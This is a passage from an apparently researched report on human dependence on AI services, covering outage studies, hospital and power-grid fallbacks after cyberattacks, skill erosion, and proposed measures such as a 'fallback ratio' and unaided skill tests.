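The researchers also disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had yet launched in Europe. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, kept working. Bonabi and colleagues doubt that many people switched to it, because they found similar falls in programming languages that Copilot supported and those it did not.

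Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared the share prices of Italian companies with those of similar European ones. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, including the risk of further bans, so they don't measure how well people worked without ChatGPT.

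None of these results is a good guide to what a ban would do now. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it, and most programmers had learned to program without it. They used it to answer questions or supply pieces of code, whereas many now hand whole tasks to coding agents. A beginner today is also less likely to benefit from losing the tool, because newer models make fewer of the mistakes that wasted time in 2023.

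### Traders and the programs they write

Financial markets record activity minute by minute, so they can show the effects of outages too short to measure in most other work. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that people traded fewer American shares while ChatGPT was down. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Chong, reports that the study covered eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, each lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, but only after about 30 minutes. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, and investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders.

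*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* estimates that trading by private investors fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. The fall does not show that investors had lost the ability to analyse a company unaided. Some may have preferred to wait for ChatGPT to return, and trading less for a morning does not necessarily leave them worse off.

More recent evidence comes from people who write programs that trade cryptocurrency automatically. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and infrastructure providers in 2025 and 2026. Wu then compared those at Anthropic and OpenAI with the public records of Ethereum, a blockchain that records when an account releases a new trading program and when that program trades.

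On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer accounts than usual released a new trading program (95% confidence interval 8% to 51% fewer). The number was about a third below normal again two days later, perhaps because the outage had interrupted programs at an earlier stage. The next day it was 23% above normal, although this could be chance. Over the four days together, about 15% fewer accounts released programs, and the confidence interval only just excludes no change. Trading programs already in use kept working as normal, since they do not need AI to run.

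This is some of the best evidence that programmers now depend on AI day to day. Wu could not see which accounts belonged to people who used AI, but the same group's releases of other kinds of program did not clearly fall, so a general slowdown is unlikely to explain the drop. The partial rebound suggests that programmers postponed some of the work and finished it later. As in Italy, though, the data cover only when people published programs. They don't measure how much people wrote in the meantime or whether they could have finished without help.

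Much larger claims about outages circulate, but no measurements support them. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a startup founder's claim that productivity there dropped by 90% after Claude failed on 24 February 2026. The claim is evidence of how dependent the founder felt, but it doesn't show how much work anyone lost.

### Four days without AI

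In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked frequent users in South Korea to give up AI chatbots and similar tools for four working days. They analysed the diaries of ten people: six students, a DJ, a content creator, a private English teacher and a junior software developer. Whenever participants wanted to use AI, they noted the purpose, how they felt and what they did instead. The researchers interviewed them afterwards.

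Participants often put tasks off, abandoned them, or accepted a lower standard. One graduate student stopped polishing emails in English, and another participant gave up organising information. Participants also misjudged how long work would take without AI, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Even searching the web felt laborious, because they had to think of keywords and try several times.

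Most participants hesitated to ask other people for help. They worried about being a burden, and one feared looking like someone who asks questions that a quick search would answer. Yet some who did ask found the help more useful than AI. Participants understood their own work better when they had to reason it through, and felt more strongly that the results were theirs.

The diaries contain signs of lost or missing skills. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug", which he blamed on copying code back and forth without understanding it. One student had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and said she would have refused to take part in a week when she had a coding assignment. The study therefore did not observe her doing the kind of task she expected to fail. The researchers also chose people who depended heavily on AI, and they did not measure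 output or skill. Oh and colleagues interpret the disruption less as a loss of skill than as a sign that people had organised their work around instant help.

A laboratory experiment separated the effect of suddenly losing AI from that of lacking skill. Researchers randomly assigned 71 students at a university in the American Midwest to work without AI, to work with ChatGPT throughout, or to expect ChatGPT and then lose it to a staged technical fault. The students answered verbal and quantitative questions and did a writing task. Those who lost ChatGPT wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected it, although neither group had its help. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally skilled, so the disruption itself is the most likely cause. The students may have planned to rely on ChatGPT and had to find another approach, or they may have been annoyed.

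The researchers then offered everyone the chance to improve their answers with an "advanced AI model" that gave wrong ones. Students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the faulty ones. The researchers call this short-term weakness "cognitive fragility". If it also occurs at work, people may trust a system too much in the hours after an outage, when it is most likely to be unstable. The results are preliminary, with only about 24 students per group, and scores on the verbal questions did not differ between the groups.

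### How often AI services fail

Outages are now common enough that many workers run into them regularly. In Wu's registry, at least one of 17 AI developers was having a disruption that affected programmers in about 14% of the hours between January 2025 and mid-October 2026. This figure counts only disruptions that lasted between one hour and a day. Most users depend on one or two of those developers, so each would have noticed far fewer disruptions.

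ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports a much-quoted count by Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Ookla found six "disruption days" across four AI services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted if a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily complaints. Claude had 39 of the 51 days in 2026, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

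The increase partly reflects growth in the number of users. Claude received almost no complaints in early 2025, when fewer people used it. If Ookla calculated the median over the whole period, more users would have made the threshold easier to pass even if Claude had failed no more often. ICT Business also describes real instability, with complaints clustering around surges in demand and new model releases.

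Complaints are good for detecting that something has gone wrong, sometimes before a company admits it, but they are a poor measure of how bad it is. During the outages of 3 September 2026, according to Notebookcheck, complaints in the United States peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok, although Claude and Grok were disrupted for longer. ChatGPT drew more complaints because it has far more users. Complaint counts also don't show whether people lost a day's work or only a recipe. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, found jokes alongside frustration and anxiety, though people who carried on quietly had little reason to post.

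### Two large withdrawals in 2026

The outages of 3 September 2026 tested the idea that one AI service can back up another. Claude began to fail at 9:26 a.m. Eastern Time and Grok at 9:30. OpenAI reported problems with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, at 10:43. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, though some requests still went through. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

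The three companies gave separate explanations, but the outages may have been linked in two ways. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX. After the Memphis failure that took Grok down, SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so Claude may have failed for the same reason. Users who then moved to ChatGPT could have overloaded it. That would fit the later start of its problems, but not OpenAI's own explanation.

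Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, warns that programs that automatically retry requests or switch providers can add to such an overload. He also points out that a failed request to an agent can leave a task half done. Whoever takes over must then work out what the agent changed. Without that information, even a skilled programmer may take longer than one who started from scratch.

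No published study appears to have measured how much work people lost on 3 September, or how much they did by hand instead. Wu's data include that day, but the main estimates combine it with many other outages.

A much longer withdrawal had begun on 12 June that year, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Nobody could be sure when the withdrawal would end, but customers could turn to other companies' models, so it tested how easily they could switch far more than whether they could work without AI. Anthropic had also opened its newest model, Claude Fable 5, to general use only on 9 June, so few people can have come to depend on it. There appears to be no published measurement of this withdrawal's effects either.

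### Hospitals and a power grid

Longer failures of older digital systems show what can happen when people cannot wait for service to return. When ransomware locks a hospital's computers, staff often return to paper for days or weeks. They write orders by hand, carry test results between departments and may have to treat patients without their full records.

Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota studied how such attacks affected older Americans covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme. The number of patients treated at the affected hospitals fell by roughly a fifth in the first week. Deaths among patients already in hospital when an attack began rose from about three to four in 100. The researchers focused on these patients because hospitals under attack may turn away milder cases, which would make the patients they still admit sicker on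 average. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients.

The fallback also relied on other hospitals. After a ransomware attack on a San Diego hospital group in May 2021, Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose by about 35%, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. If every hospital in the city had lost the same system at once, patients could not have gone to a nearby hospital where it still worked.

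When a hospital loses its computers and switches to paper, it keeps its doctors' medical judgement, because the computers mainly stored and moved information. But working on paper is a skill, and staff who trained after electronic records arrived may never have learned it. A hospital that depended on AI for diagnosis could lose its information system and some of its judgement at the same time. The deaths after ransomware attacks are therefore a warning about how much harm a poor fallback can cause, but they can't be used to estimate the harm from losing medical AI.

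Ukraine's electricity companies coped better. On 23 December 2015, attackers took control of computers at three regional companies, disconnected substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that operators used to control the substations remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Some security experts warned afterwards that American grids might take longer to recover because they were more automated and some had no manual controls.

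The Ukrainian companies had all four components of fallback competence: people who knew the equipment, switches that worked without the computers, a way to organise the work, and enough staff to do it. They restored power quickly, but months later some control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to keep operating parts of the network by hand. Staff can restore power in an evening and catch up on sleep afterwards, but running a grid by hand for months requires enough workers to cover every shift.

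### Accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) describes a well-known case in which a company permanently stopped using the software that automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Accountants must record what these assets are worth and spread their cost over the years in which the company uses them. Without the software, the company's accountants struggled with work they were supposed to understand.

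Nobody had noticed the problem earlier, because the accounts kept coming out as expected. In a later paper on the company, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that relying on the software had made staff and managers complacent. The accountants became less aware of what the software was doing, made less effort to keep up their knowledge and checked the results less carefully, which made them rely on it even more.

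The case is valuable because the accountants could not put off the work until the software returned. Frimpong cites it to argue that displaced judgement does not return by itself. But it covers only one company, and the researchers had no tests of the accountants from before the software arrived. Some may have forgotten how to do the work, and others may never have learned it. The software also followed fixed rules and did one narrow task, whereas a general AI system can take over many parts of a job at once.

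### What a short outage cannot reveal

The accountants had to do the work themselves, but a programmer whose AI agent has failed for an hour usually does not. Suppose a task takes one hour with AI and six by hand. If the AI will be back in three hours, a programmer who waits will finish in four hours instead of six. Waiting makes sense both for a highly skilled programmer and for one who could not do the task without AI, so an observer could not tell them apart. They would behave differently only if the outage lasted longer or the task could not wait.

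Participants in the diary study knew that they would have AI again after four days, and one said afterwards, "I've been putting things off." Postponing work in this way could make people look either worse or better prepared than they are. Output may fall during an outage because competent people chose to wait, and it may recover quickly afterwards only because the AI returned and cleared the backlog. Recovery time is therefore a useful indicator of fallback competence only when people did the work themselves.

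The outages measured so far also ended before some of the most important problems could appear. A team can cover for its weakest members for an afternoon, and its one remaining expert can work late for a night or two. After a month, the team would need enough skilled people to share the load, and its postponed tasks would start to come due. On the other hand, people might work faster in the third week than in the first as old skills came back, which the measured outages were also too short to show.

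Companies with a legal duty to plan for outages face the same difficulty when they rehearse. If staff know the AI will return on Monday, they can leave the hard tasks until then, and the exercise will appear to go well. To find out whether staff could manage without the AI, the company would have to choose work that cannot wait and require them to finish it before the AI comes back.

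## Can a society's ability to operate without AI be measured?

A company can learn how well it would cope with an AI outage by switching off its AI and giving staff urgent work. A government would need the same information about hospitals, banks, power companies and software firms, and no country appears to collect it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* found no system that estimates how sustained AI use changes a whole population's unaided ability. AI companies can analyse millions of conversations, but these do not show what users could do alone. Experiments test that directly, but usually on a thousand people at most. Good measures are possible for individual services, and a few professions already have some of them, but a single score for a whole society would be much harder to defend.

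### The fallback ratio

The fallback ratio is the output people could produce without AI, divided by the output they now produce with it. It is the product of three factors:

fallback ratio = (staff now ÷ staff before AI) × (unaided skill now ÷ unaided skill before AI) × (output before AI ÷ output now)

Multiplying the staff and skill factors gives the share of the old output that people could still produce. The output factor converts this into a share of today's output. Skill here means the average worker's unaided output, so the skill factor covers both deskilling and never-skilling.

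Suppose, using invented numbers, 100 people used to make 100 units a week. With AI, 60 people make 200 units, and their unaided skill is 10% lower than the old team's. Without AI they would make 60 × 0.9 = 54 units. That is 54% of the old output but only 27% of today's (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27).

| Situation | Weekly output | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people with AI | 200 | |
| No AI, but all 100 people with their old skill | 100 | 100 |
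| No AI and only 60 people | 60 | 40 |
| No AI, 60 people and 10% less skill | 54 | 6 |

Deskilling accounts for only six of the 146 missing units. Subtracting the loss of skill before the loss of staff would raise that to only ten. Most of the gap exists because the AI made the team far more productive and the company then employed fewer people. Retraining all 60 people to the old standard would raise the ratio only from 27% to 30%.

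The ratio can fall without the fallback getting worse. If a better model raised output to 400 units, the ratio would drop to 13.5%, although the team could still make 54 units by hand. Whether 54 units are enough depends on the minimum that customers need. They would be enough at either ratio if customers needed 50, but far too few if customers had come to need 150. A useful measure therefore has to compare unaided output with that minimum as well as with today's output.

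The calculation also assumes that the old tools still work and that the people who left were no better or worse than those who stayed. It leaves out overtime and any retired colleagues who might return. The ratio is a rough estimate for a particular moment, since output on the first day without AI could differ greatly from output a month later.

Payroll and production records can supply the staff and output figures, but skill is harder to observe. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) suggests that firms measure it by withholding AI from some tasks, or by looking at cases workers handled alone because the AI was unavailable or had failed. Withholding AI would give better evidence, because cases where an AI fails are probably harder than usual and could make competent workers look weak.

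### Testing people without AI

The most direct measure of skill is a test in which a random sample of workers does typical tasks without AI. In the UK, everyone who reads breast-screening X-rays must take part in a similar testing scheme called PERFORMS. According to *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023), the scheme offers a set of 60 cases twice a year, and recent work has found that the results accurately reflect how well people read real X-rays.

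Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, analysed results from 1,258 readers on ten of these sets from 2012 to 2023. On average, readers recalled 87.5% of the breasts that had cancer and correctly cleared 79.2% of those that did not. Clinics were only beginning to use AI in routine screening at the end of this period, so the results are a rare baseline for unaided skill.

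Even this scheme could mislead. The organisers choose difficult cases and include many cancers (27% of the breasts in these sets had cancer). Readers know they are taking a test and may concentrate harder than they do in their usual work. Each set also contains different cases, and average scores varied between sets, so a lower score one year might only mean that the X-rays were harder to read. Repeating some cases would make years easier to compare, provided readers did not remember them.

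General abilities have a much larger baseline. The OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* tests about 5,000 people aged 16 to 65 in each participating country, in their homes. The latest round covered 160,000 adults in 31 countries in 2022 and 2023, according to slides by Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. Generative AI was new to most people then. The OECD can compare 27 of these countries with earlier rounds. But the survey covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving, not the skills of any particular job. A country could keep its scores while losing everyone who knew how to run a payment system by hand. The survey also runs only once every ten years, so a rapid decline could go unnoticed for most of a decade.

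A test of job skills would need supervision and a large sample. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* recommends supervised tests without AI, some taken after a delay and some with unfamiliar problems. Without supervision, people can use AI secretly. On one large learning platform that the paper describes, scores on supervised tests fell after ChatGPT's release, while scores on unsupervised tests rose. The paper suggests planning studies to detect differences of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations between students who use AI in different ways, which would take thousands of participants.

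### Drills and real outages

A fallback needs skilled people, enough staff, working tools and a procedure that people can follow. A skills test measures only the first of these, but a planned drill in which an organisation switches off its AI tests them all. There appears to be no public collection of results from such drills, even for the British financial firms that must plan for severe disruption. Managers can also make a drill too easy by announcing it in advance or choosing a quiet day.

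*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a score that an organisation could use for its drills, which captures both how far performance falls and how long it stays low. The researcher measures performance before a disruption, expresses each later result as a percentage of that baseline, capped at 100%, and averages the percentages.

Liu tried this on data from an earlier chess experiment in which the AI's advice suddenly became much worse. Players chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 20.8% in the next five rounds and 32.8% in the last five. The last two figures are 30% and 47% of the baseline, so players kept about 38.5% of their earlier performance on average. If the baseline is all 20 earlier rounds, the same play scores 44.3%.

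The chess players received bad advice rather than losing access to advice. The moves they chose before seeing it did not get clearly worse, so the damage came from how they responded to it. A drill without AI could use the same arithmetic, but its score would measure a different ability. Liu warns that a score means little without the task, the baseline, the type of disruption and the period it covers.

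Real outages are less artificial than drills, and after one an organisation can record how long it took to restore the minimum service. Liu and colleagues, writing on resilience in the AI era, recommend tracking recovery times along with near misses and cases in which people overrode the AI. Financial firms in the European Union must already classify and report serious failures of their computer systems, which could provide some of the data. AI companies' outage records are less useful because they show when the AI came back but don't show when a customer managed to work without it.

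Recovery times are evidence of a society's ability to operate without AI only when people did the work themselves. Outages also differ in length, timing and severity, so recovery that slows from one outage to the next could be a warning sign only if the outages were similar.

### Counting people and procedures

The number of people qualified to work unaided gives some idea of whether a fallback could last for weeks. Their ages matter too, because a profession whose qualified members are mostly over 60 could lose most of them within a decade. Professional registers can supply these figures for doctors and pilots, but not for programmers or most office workers.

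A qualification also does not prove that someone can still do the job. Taib and colleagues note that readers in British breast screening must examine at least 5,000 X-rays a year. Meeting that minimum shows that a reader is in practice, but as AI takes over part of the reading, the total will become a weaker measure of unaided skill unless the register separates X-rays read with AI from those read without it. Younger people who trained with AI may hold the same certificate as older colleagues without ever having worked without it.

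Governments could also count the share of critical services that have a rehearsed procedure for working without AI. By asking for evidence of a recent rehearsal, inspectors could identify fallbacks that exist only on paper. Existing figures measure AI use instead. Shelby cites a survey published by British financial authorities in November 2024 in which about three-quarters of firms were using AI, but this figure does not show how many could manage without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to make society resilient to harm from AI as uneven and largely untested.

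Even counting the services that depend on AI is difficult. Shelby points out that AI often arrives inside a purchased product or a team's workflow without anyone entering it in the firm's records. A simple percentage of services that depend on AI would also give a hospital's emergency department the same weight as a minor booking service. Shelby sorts AI systems by how easily a firm could replace them, taking into account how critical they are. The sorting still relies on judgement, and Shelby suggests developing a numerical score for the time and effort replacement would take.

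Firms can also overstate their combined fallback capacity by relying on the same people. If ten banks each plan to hire the same 50 contractors during an outage, each plan may look sound on its own, but the contractors cannot work for all ten at once.

### Job data and questionnaires

Occupational databases cover far more jobs than any test, but they describe what jobs involve rather than how well workers can do them. The best known is O*NET, an American database of the skills, knowledge and tasks involved in each occupation. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) used O*NET records from 2011 to 2025 and found that occupations more exposed to AI came to require a narrower range of capabilities, although greater exposure was also associated with higher requirements for some capabilities within an occupation. Neither result shows how well people in those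 jobs could work without AI, because workers can keep a skill their job no longer requires or lose one it still does.

Other measures show where AI could affect work. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) estimates how far AI's capabilities overlap with the skills people use in their jobs. It compares this estimate to a map of earthquake zones, which identifies exposure without predicting when an earthquake will happen. A high score would be a good reason to test a profession, but it would not prove deskilling.

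*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* combined O*NET with data on how people used Claude, and found that use was concentrated in occupations that require more education. Such data could also help governments decide whom to test first. But the paper also gives reason to be careful about sorting jobs automatically. Its author tried to classify the thinking involved in 2,644 O*NET tasks by the first verb in each description. Two people who classified a sample of 100 tasks from the full descriptions agreed well with each other but only moderately with the verb method.

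Questionnaires about dependence are cheap and can reach people in any occupation. Oh and colleagues used part of one, LLM-D12, to choose participants for a study in which people went four days without AI. Possible scores ranged from 6 to 36. The content creator used AI more than 20 times a day but had the lowest score, 16, while the private English teacher used it six to ten times a day and scored 26. The junior developer who said he could not even catch a bug scored 24, slightly below the teacher.

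These scores may reflect how much people feel they need AI, which could help predict how disruptive an outage would be for them, but they are a poor substitute for testing skill. Someone may feel dependent because AI saves them hours of tedious work that they could still do well. Others may not realise that they have lost ability, just as the Turkish students did not realise that they had learned less with a chatbot.

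### A formula for amplification and delegation

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes formulas for telling whether AI extends people's abilities (amplification) or gradually replaces them (delegation). The formulas use three scores on the same kind of task: the person's alone, the AI's alone, and the two together. In the paper's invented example, an operator looking for the cause of a machine fault is right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and the two together 92%.

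| Measure | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Amplification Index | (joint score − better solo score) ÷ better solo score | 0.15 |
| Dependency Ratio | AI's solo score ÷ joint score | 0.87 |
| Human Reliance Index | 1 − Dependency Ratio | 0.13 |
| Human Cognitive Drift Rate | change in the person's unaided score ÷ time between tests | needs a second test |

An organisation could observe all of these in work where answers are clearly right or wrong. It could run the AI alone on old cases, record how well people do with it, and regularly test the same people without it. This would be much harder for work such as negotiating a contract or designing a building, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good result.

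But most of the formulas would not detect a collapse in human skill. Suppose the operator's unaided accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, while the AI's solo score stayed at 80% and the joint score stayed at 92% because the AI improved in their joint work. The amplification index would still be 0.15 and the dependency ratio still 0.87, because neither uses the operator's unaided score. Only the drift rate would show the loss. It measures the same change as the skill factor in the fallback ratio, but as a rate instead of a total.

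The speed of decline alone can also be misleading. Di Santi and Florida tested their formulas on 1,000 simulated workers. In one set of simulations, they varied how fast unused skills decayed. Near the end, the workers' average remaining skill ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 on a scale of zero to one, but the drift rate was close to zero in every case, probably because skills had already settled at their new levels. An employer who began testing at that point would find no further decline and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

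The drift rate is therefore useful only alongside a baseline from before the decline. The formulas also omit how many people remain, although staff cuts did far more damage than deskilling in the illustration above. The framework could help an employer monitor a particular task, but it does not measure a society's fallback competence.

### Missing baselines and moving targets

Most professions have nothing like PERFORMS, and it is becoming harder to find people who will work without AI. In August 2025, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began an experiment with 57 experienced software developers, randomly deciding which of their tasks they could use AI for. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One participant compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking". Between 30% and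 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and another participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

METR was trying to measure how much AI speeds up programming, and concluded that its estimate was probably too low because some developers chose not to work without AI. Such refusals could also distort a test of fallback competence. If the people who refuse are those who would struggle most without AI, the remaining volunteers will make the profession look better prepared than it is. But refusing doesn't prove that someone has lost the skill, since some may refuse only because working by hand is slow. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers.

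Where no old test results exist, researchers could compare people who use AI heavily with people who rarely use it, but the two groups may have differed from the start. Testing workers now and repeating the test later would be more reliable. This cannot measure skills already lost, but it can show whether further losses follow.

A baseline also becomes less useful as standards change. Some of METR's developers said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, including how much documentation and how many tests they wrote. If programs now come with more thorough tests than in 2021, counting programs would understate how much output has grown and make the fallback ratio look too high. The minimum acceptable standard can shift too. Customers who once waited two days for an answer may now expect one in a minute, but in an emergency they might accept two days again. An evaluator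 should fix the minimum before a drill, or managers may lower it afterwards to match whatever staff achieved.

Some work was never done before AI. METR's developers also reported that they attempted different types of task once they had AI agents. Suppose a company now uses AI to analyse every customer call, which nobody did before. The three-factor calculation can't be used here because there was no earlier staff or output. The company can still ask what would happen if the analysis stopped. If the analysis only helps with marketing, the company needs no fallback. If it has become the main way of detecting fraud, the company needs another way to detect enough fraud, even if nobody can replace the analysis itself.

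Tests can also give misleading results when people do not try. In Liu and colleagues' second online experiment on fractions, participants who had mainly used AI to get answers later skipped 13% of the problems they had to solve alone, compared with 5% among those who had mainly asked for hints. Skipping had no consequences for them, but the same people might try harder in a real emergency, with patients or customers waiting. Test organisers could reduce the problem by paying for correct answers and reporting skipped questions separately from wrong ones. They should not discard the skipped questions, because someone who gives up quickly during an outage is also a weak fallback.

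### One index or separate measures?

Combining sectors into a national index would add further problems. Suppose five sectors could each be scored by the share of their minimum service that people could provide without AI. Four score 90% and electricity scores 10%. The average is 74%, but hospitals, banks and water companies could not stay at 90% for long without power. Using the lowest score instead would show the failure in electricity, but an unimportant sector could then set the whole index. A better formula would have to account for how each service depends on the others, which may only become clear when they fail together.

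A related attempt to measure national resilience ran into similar difficulties. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a country is to harm from advanced AI, how well it could respond to a shock and how well it could adapt afterwards. The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, not the loss of AI services. When the researchers tried it on Australia, they did not calculate an overall score. They had no agreed level of resilience to compare the country with. Some of the data were out of date, and much of the available information consisted of rankings against other countries, which can place a country high even if it is badly prepared.

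Gandhi and colleagues still found specific weaknesses, such as gaps in stockpiles for health emergencies. Separate measures can also reveal weaknesses in fallback competence, and at present they are much easier to defend than an index. For each critical service, a government could publish the minimum output people need, the output staff achieved in the latest drill, how long they kept it up, and how many staff had recently passed an unaided test. It could also check whether other services depend on the same people. The fallback ratio can help explain the results within a service by distinguishing a shortage of staff from a loss of skill. It is of little use for comparing a hospital with a bank, because one might be safe at 30% and the other in serious trouble at 80%.

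## Is that ability declining?

That ability is probably declining in some occupations, but nobody has shown a decline across a whole profession, let alone a whole society. Hardly anyone regularly tests people without AI, so most available figures measure something less direct, such as what jobs require, how many beginners employers hire or how worried people are. These figures can help identify where a decline is likely, but not whether one has happened.

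### Repeated tests

The largest recent test is PISA, which the OECD gives to 15-year-olds in many countries every few years. Euronews reports on the latest round, from 2025, in *Pupils getting worse at reading, maths and science, PISA study shows* (2026). The OECD called the falls in reading and maths sharp in its press release. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, describes results as largely stagnant or still falling in many countries in *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026).

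PISA measures unaided ability fairly directly, because pupils take it under supervision. But AI cannot explain the whole decline, because scores had already dropped by an unprecedented amount in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. Education International blames shorter attention spans and a shortage of teachers as well as excessive use of AI. Downes (2026) points out in *PISA 2025* that the OECD's release mentions socio-economic factors, digital distraction and AI, but not the pandemic. The scores alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

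There are no comparable trend data for adults, because the OECD has not repeated its adult survey since generative AI spread. For working professionals, the most direct evidence still comes from colonoscopy, where doctors' unaided detection rate fell in a Polish study but not in Japanese and Norwegian ones.

In a much smaller study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute in three waves over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also solved four maths problems, with ChatGPT if they wished. Those who used it were less confident on the harder problems that they could prove the answer was right.

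This is weak evidence of a loss of ability. Hümmer and colleagues recruited whoever was willing, the group changed between waves, and there was no comparison group without AI. With 23 people, one person shifts a percentage by more than four points. Participants got 95% of answers right on the simplest problem and 48% on the most complex, but this is a difference between problems, not a decline over time. The scores also don't measure unaided ability, since participants could use ChatGPT.

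### What jobs require

The longest data series describes what jobs require, not what people can do. Cantarella and colleagues used O*NET, the American occupational database, to study how job requirements changed between 2011 and 2025. O*NET surveys workers about roughly 120 capabilities, divided into abilities (lasting traits such as deductive reasoning or stamina), skills (developed capacities such as critical thinking) and knowledge (of fields such as law or chemistry). Each capability gets one score for its importance to the occupation and another for the level the job requires. The researchers multiplied the two scores and calculated how much the product had changed.

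One measure of exposure to AI used AI models' results from 2023 to 2025 on 383 benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI can do. A language model matched each benchmark to the human capabilities with the most similar descriptions. The other measure counted AI-related articles and papers containing words associated with each capability.

The two measures of exposure correlate strongly across occupations (0.79) but weakly across capabilities (0.24). The benchmark measure ranks deductive reasoning first and chemistry near the bottom, next to physical strength, even though several of the benchmarks test science. The article count ranks stamina first. Cantarella and colleagues attribute this to interest in robots, but their search terms included "sustained performance", which can describe a computer as easily as a person.

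Within each occupation, requirements rose slightly more for capabilities that were more exposed to AI, whether these were abilities, skills or knowledge. Requirements rose about half a percentage point more for capabilities whose exposure was 0.25 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

The pattern reversed when the researchers combined all the capabilities in each occupation. In occupations with 0.25 more exposure, total requirements fell by about 3.5 percentage points more on the benchmark measure and 6.5 more on the article count. Of the three kinds of capability, only abilities had a statistically significant fall, and the falls in skills and knowledge could be due to chance.

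Cantarella and colleagues conclude that AI is making jobs narrower and more specialised. But the total they rely on would also fall if a job required slightly less of every capability, so it does not cleanly measure how many different capabilities the job needs.

The timing makes it harder still to blame AI. The study compares only the start and end of the period, and ChatGPT appeared when nearly 12 of the 14 years had passed. O*NET does not update every occupation each year, so where a 2025 figure was missing, the researchers used the most recent earlier one. They excluded an occupation only if its last update came before 2013, so some of the "2025" requirements could be older than generative AI.

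Even perfectly dated job descriptions would not measure workers' abilities. If software starts reconciling a company's accounts, an accountant answering O*NET's survey might rate arithmetic as less important than before, yet still be able to reconcile the accounts by hand. A rising requirement is just as ambiguous, because a job may demand better writing that AI now produces. Falling requirements are still a useful early warning, since they suggest that people are getting less practice.

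### Fewer beginners

Hiring figures help predict how many people will be able to take over from AI in future, though they don't measure anyone's skill. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a sharp fall since 2022 in the employment of early-career workers in American occupations exposed to AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites later work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that the fall was in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

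Until the experienced workers retire, this could make a workforce look better prepared, because the average worker would have more experience.

It is less clear that AI caused the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found the same pattern in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots had not cut early-career jobs more than other workplaces. Employers may have hired fewer beginners because demand was weak in the same occupations, or because they expected AI to do the work soon. The reason hardly matters for whether people could take over if AI failed later, because beginners who are not hired cannot learn the job.

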